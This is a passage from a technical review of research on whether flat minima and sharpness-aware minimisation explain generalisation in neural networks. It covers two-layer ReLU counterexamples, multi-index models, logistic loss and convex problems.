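3. Switch the units on or off in any combination. Each unit has so little weight in the flatness limit that a huge number of them can be on at once.
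4. To learn which units are on, one needs training examples in most of the caps.

Because of the last step, the error falls no faster than N^(−2/(d+1)). The table shows how much more data it takes to halve this lower bound on the generalisation gap, and compares the bound with a known guarantee of about N^(−1/4) for networks trained with weight decay.

| Inputs d | Flat solutions need at least | Small weights need at most |
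|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 times the data | 16 times the data |
| 10 | 45 times | 16 times |
| 20 | 1,400 times | 16 times |

These figures omit constants and logarithms. Flatness still guarantees that the gap eventually vanishes, but in 20 dimensions the guarantee has little practical value.

Gradient descent seems to find solutions of this kind. Liang and colleagues trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function of ten inputs. With a large step size, it reached a minimum with a curvature of only about 2.2, but the squared error was about 1.1, as large as the noise variance. The units kept large weights, but each was active on at most about 10% of the examples. Liang and colleagues call this pattern neural shattering. With a small step size and weight decay, the squared error was 0.055.

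Flatness therefore restricts the function here, but mainly in the parts that many training points share. Weight decay, by contrast, penalises a unit's weights however few examples activate it. The theorems cover only two-layer networks and inputs spread evenly over a ball, and real images or text may be harder to shatter.

### Small changes of architecture

In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) show that adding a single set of weights can break the link between flatness and generalisation. Their inputs are lists of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. They compare two-layer ReLU networks that fit the training data exactly, and measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian.

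If the hidden units have no bias (a constant added to their input), every flattest network generalises when N exceeds d by a logarithmic factor. The average squared error is then of order d/N, up to logarithms. With that many examples, a unit without bias cannot respond to only a few of them, so low curvature limits the combined size of its incoming and outgoing weights.

A unit with a bias can be active on exactly one training input, because every input is a corner of a cube and a plane can separate any corner from the rest. A network with one such unit per training example memorises the data and outputs zero on every other input. With d = 30 and N = 100, it is right on 100 of the roughly one billion possible inputs.

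This memorising network is also as flat as any exact fit can be. In any exact fit, the squared gradient of the prediction at each example is at least 2‖x‖|y|, where x includes an appended constant 1, and the memorising network attains this bound at every example. With d = 30, its trace is 4√31, or about 22.3. A network with four active units that computes the correct rule for every input has the same trace, so curvature measured by the trace does not distinguish the two networks.

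Wen and colleagues also trained each architecture with SAM, using one example for each uphill step.

| Two-layer ReLU network | All flattest fits generalise | SAM generalised |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

In the network with bias, SAM reached a much flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay, but predicted much worse. The network in the last row uses layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden units' outputs for each example. A memorising network is again among the flattest, yet SAM found a network that generalised almost perfectly, so something other than flatness must have led SAM to it.

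The proof for batch normalisation assumes an unusually complete training set, but SAM did not need one in the experiment. Nearly all the weight in that network was on the first two inputs, the only ones that matter.

### Labels that depend on a few directions

Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, argue that flatness predicts generalisation better on more typical data. Their inputs are Gaussian vectors with d entries, and the labels depend on only a few directions of the input (a multi-index model). The network has one hidden layer, no bias, and an activation, such as ReLU or squaring, for which multiplying the input by a positive number only rescales the output.

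Giving each network the flatness of its flattest rescaled copy removes the rescaling problem. Suppose a hidden ReLU unit has an incoming weight vector of length 1 and an outgoing weight a. If we multiply the incoming weights by s and divide a by s, the unit's share of the trace is roughly proportional to s² + a²d/s². The smallest value of this expression over all s is 2|a|√d, so the flatness of the whole network is proportional to √d Σ|aⱼ|, which is again a norm, this time of the outgoing weights.

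From this they derive two results for N = d:

- Fits whose hidden units point away from the relevant directions are much sharper than the flattest fits, for ReLU by a factor of about √N. Their activations are almost unrelated to the labels, so fitting the labels takes large outgoing weights.
- If all outgoing weights are about as small as an exact fit allows, the test error goes to zero as N grows. Such fits exist if a similar network can approximate the true function closely and the labels contain very little noise. With 1,000 examples and 2,000 hidden units, the noise must have a standard deviation of less than about 0.0007, for labels of typical size 1.

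The second result is about small weights, and the argument that flatness implies small weights is weaker. The formula √d Σ|aⱼ| assumes that each unit is active on about half of the training examples. This holds for directions chosen independently of the sample, but training uses the sample to choose them. With N = d, each example has a direction orthogonal to all the other examples. A network with one unit along each of these directions, tilted slightly so that it is inactive on the other examples, can fit any labels. This network reaches the same lower limit of 2‖x‖|y| as the memorising network of Wen and colleagues, so it is one of the flattest exact fits even though it has no bias. The theorem of Wen and colleagues avoids this case by requiring more examples than dimensions.

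Vardhan and colleagues attribute the earlier counterexample to its discrete inputs, but this construction works for Gaussian inputs. Their result is best read as covering hidden directions that do not adapt to single training examples. They also used such directions in their simulations, where they drew them at random, fixed how closely they matched the true ones, and solved for the flattest outgoing weights. The flattest solutions generalised in most cases, but not with ReLU when the labels depended on one direction.

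### Logistic loss

Squared error penalises a prediction that overshoots its label, whereas logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−yf(x))) for labels y of 1 or −1, always falls as the score on the correct side grows. The loss also becomes flatter as that score grows, and this confidence effect complicated the measurements in the previous section.

Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, turn this into a theorem for one-input ReLU networks, the same kind that cannot overfit at a flat minimum under squared error. Take N evenly spaced inputs with any labels, including pure noise. There is a network that gives every training example a score of size h on the correct side, and the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian is at most a constant times

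(N²h + 1)e^(−h).

With N = 100, this expression is about 4.5 at h = 10 and 0.0004 at h = 20. The network fits the noise with increasingly steep lines, which raises the curvature in proportion to N²h, but the exponential factor outweighs this increase when h is large. An arbitrarily complicated function can therefore have arbitrarily low curvature.

Flatness still limits how much the network's slope can change between the outermost training points where its score is small, because the logistic loss has substantial curvature there. Qiao and Wang show that if a flat fit converges to the truth as N grows, however slowly, its excess loss falls at the nearly optimal rate N^(−2/5) in the region where the true labels are uncertain. A separate theorem guarantees a small generalisation gap for networks with small weights, without using flatness.

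In their experiments, gradient descent with a constant step size did not reach the flat solutions that fit noise, especially with many examples. The theorem proves that flatness alone cannot explain why training avoided these solutions, but it does not identify the reason.

### Convex problems

Flatness fails most clearly to predict generalisation in convex problems, where there are no hidden units to rescale. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2026) uses a strict definition of flatness, under which the training loss is exactly zero everywhere within a distance ρ₀ of the minimum.

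In their example, each training example z is a random list of 2^N zeros and ones, where N is the number of examples. The model has one weight per position and one extra weight u, and all the weights together have length at most 1. The loss on an example is

½ max(0, √(Σ zᵢwᵢ² + u²) − ρ₀)².

With ten examples there are 1,024 positions, and the chance that at least one of them is zero in all ten examples is about 63%. If there is such a position, setting its weight to 1 and all others to 0 gives zero training loss, and the loss stays zero within a distance ρ₀ of these weights. But half of all new examples have a one in that position, and the model makes an error on each of them. With ρ₀ = 0.1, the average loss on new data is about 0.2.

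Setting only the extra weight, to u = ρ₀, gives zero loss on every possible example. This solution is sharp, though, because increasing u by a small δ raises the training loss by ½δ².

Here, much as in least squares, the flat directions are the ones the training examples do not constrain. The loss is as flat when an unconstrained weight is 1 as when it is 0, so low curvature does not make the solution simpler in any useful sense.

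The all-zero solution is also flat and perfect, so an algorithm might still find a flat minimum that generalises well. Schliserman and colleagues show that sharpness-aware training need not find one. They first study gradient descent on the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights, which is what SAM approximates. On a suitable problem, this method reaches a flat minimum after T steps of size η, but the loss on new data is of order η²(ρ − ρ₀)²T. Each step moves the weights by η(ρ − ρ₀) in a new direction that matters only for new data. With η = 1 and ρ − ρ₀ = 0.05, 400 steps at right angles move the weights a distance of 0.05 × √400 = 1, which is as far as they can go.

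SAM may also end at a sharp minimum when a flat one exists, so its test loss can be of order η²ρ²T even when its training loss goes to zero. Gradient descent with a suitable step size has a test loss of order 1/N in this setting.

These worst-case constructions need a number of weights that grows exponentially with N, specific loss functions, and a search radius larger than the flat region. They do not suggest that SAM usually does worse than gradient descent, and the experiments on image networks suggest the opposite. Schliserman and colleagues leave open whether a convex problem exists in which every flat minimum generalises badly.
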